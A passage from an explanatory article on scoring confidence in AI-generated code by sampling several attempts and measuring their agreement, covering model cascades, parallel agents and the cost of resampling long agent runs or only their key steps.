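samples instead of five, a saving of 42%. The price is more false agreement. If the model produces the main output's behaviour only 60% of the time, two samples will both match it 36% of the time, whereas five will all match it only 8% of the time. An early "two out of two" is therefore weaker evidence than "five out of five", and the tool should calibrate the two results separately. Tasks that need the second round also take longer, because the user waits for the slowest sample of each round.

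Wei and colleagues tested a related idea, in which agreement among cheap models decides whether to call an expensive one. On each LiveCodeBench problem, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-Coder-30B each write five programs. The system runs them on the problem's public tests, lets the models repair failures, and groups the programs that pass by their behaviour on further inputs. It then computes

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda - \tfrac{1}{2}\hat{u}$$

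where λ is the share of programs that pass the public tests and $\hat{u}$ is the entropy of the behavioural clusters, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If *S* is at least 0.3, the system returns a program from the largest cluster. Otherwise it asks a stronger model for 15 programs.

If all ten programs pass the tests and behave alike, *S* is 0.5 and the system stops. If all ten pass but one behaves differently, *S* is about 0.27 (weighting the programs equally), and the system calls the stronger model. It also calls the stronger model when only half of the programs pass, because *S* then cannot exceed 0.25 however well they agree.

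With Qwen3-Coder-485B as the stronger model, the system solved 86.1% of the problems. Always drawing 20 programs from that model, with repairs, solved 87.7% but used nearly three times as much computation. With gpt-oss-20B as the stronger model, the system used 63% less computation but solved 88.7% instead of 90.6%, which means about a fifth more failures. The method also relies on public tests, which most programming requests don't include. If the weaker models repeat the same error and the tests miss it, the system never sends the problem to the stronger model.

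### Products that already make several attempts

If a product already generates several samples for a task, a confidence score requires only comparing them, with no extra sampling cost. In June 2025, OpenAI's coding agent Codex added an option to generate several answers to one task so that the user can pick the best. In October 2025, the code editor Cursor began letting up to eight agents work on one prompt in parallel.

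Such a product could mark where the attempts differ, or show an input on which they behave differently, so that the user doesn't have to read four versions of the same change. The attempts have to be independent, because agreement shows little if one agent read another's solution before writing its own. If the product picks the most typical attempt, it should not report that attempt's agreement with the others as if it had picked at random, unless it calibrated the score on attempts chosen the same way.

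Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. If each one handles a different part of the job, they aren't repeating the same task, so their outputs can't be checked for agreement.

### When one run takes hours

Repeating a moderate coding session is affordable. In Anthropic's example, a one-hour session with Claude Opus 5 uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens, and costs $0.525 with caching. Six such runs would cost $3.15, much less than an hour of a programmer's time.

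Longer runs cost more because an agent rereads its growing history at every step. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an agent based on Fable 5.2 takes 200 steps, each adding 500 tokens of its own output and 500 tokens of results from its tools. Its history averages about 100,000 tokens, so it reads about 20 million tokens from the cache in total, for $4. Storing the history costs $2 and the output costs $4, so the run costs $10. Six runs would cost about $60. They share the initial prompt, but their histories differ from the first steps onwards, so caching reduces the cost of extra runs much less than it did for single outputs.

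Time is the bigger obstacle. Six parallel runs take as long as the slowest one, and a run that gets stuck could delay the agreement score for hours. Comparing the results is also harder, since two agents may change different files and both succeed. Some runs can't be repeated safely, for example when the agent sends emails or alters a live database.

Resampling only the important steps is cheaper. With a history of 100,000 tokens, one more version of the next step costs about 4 cents in the example above, half for reading the history and half for the output. Five extra versions of ten important steps would cost $2, adding 20% to the price of the run, compared with 500% for five extra full runs. They would take seconds, and the agent could pause for a person's approval if the versions disagreed about something risky, such as deleting a directory. Gros and Devanbu mention earlier work in which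 Bhatt and colleagues resampled shell commands to estimate whether the commands could be trusted.

It is hard to decide which steps are important, because many disagreements are only about order. One sample may read the configuration file first and another the tests, and both may then make the same change. Agreement on each step also doesn't show that the whole plan will work. A tool could resample the plan at the start and the irreversible actions later, then compare complete runs only where the result justifies the extra compute, money and time.
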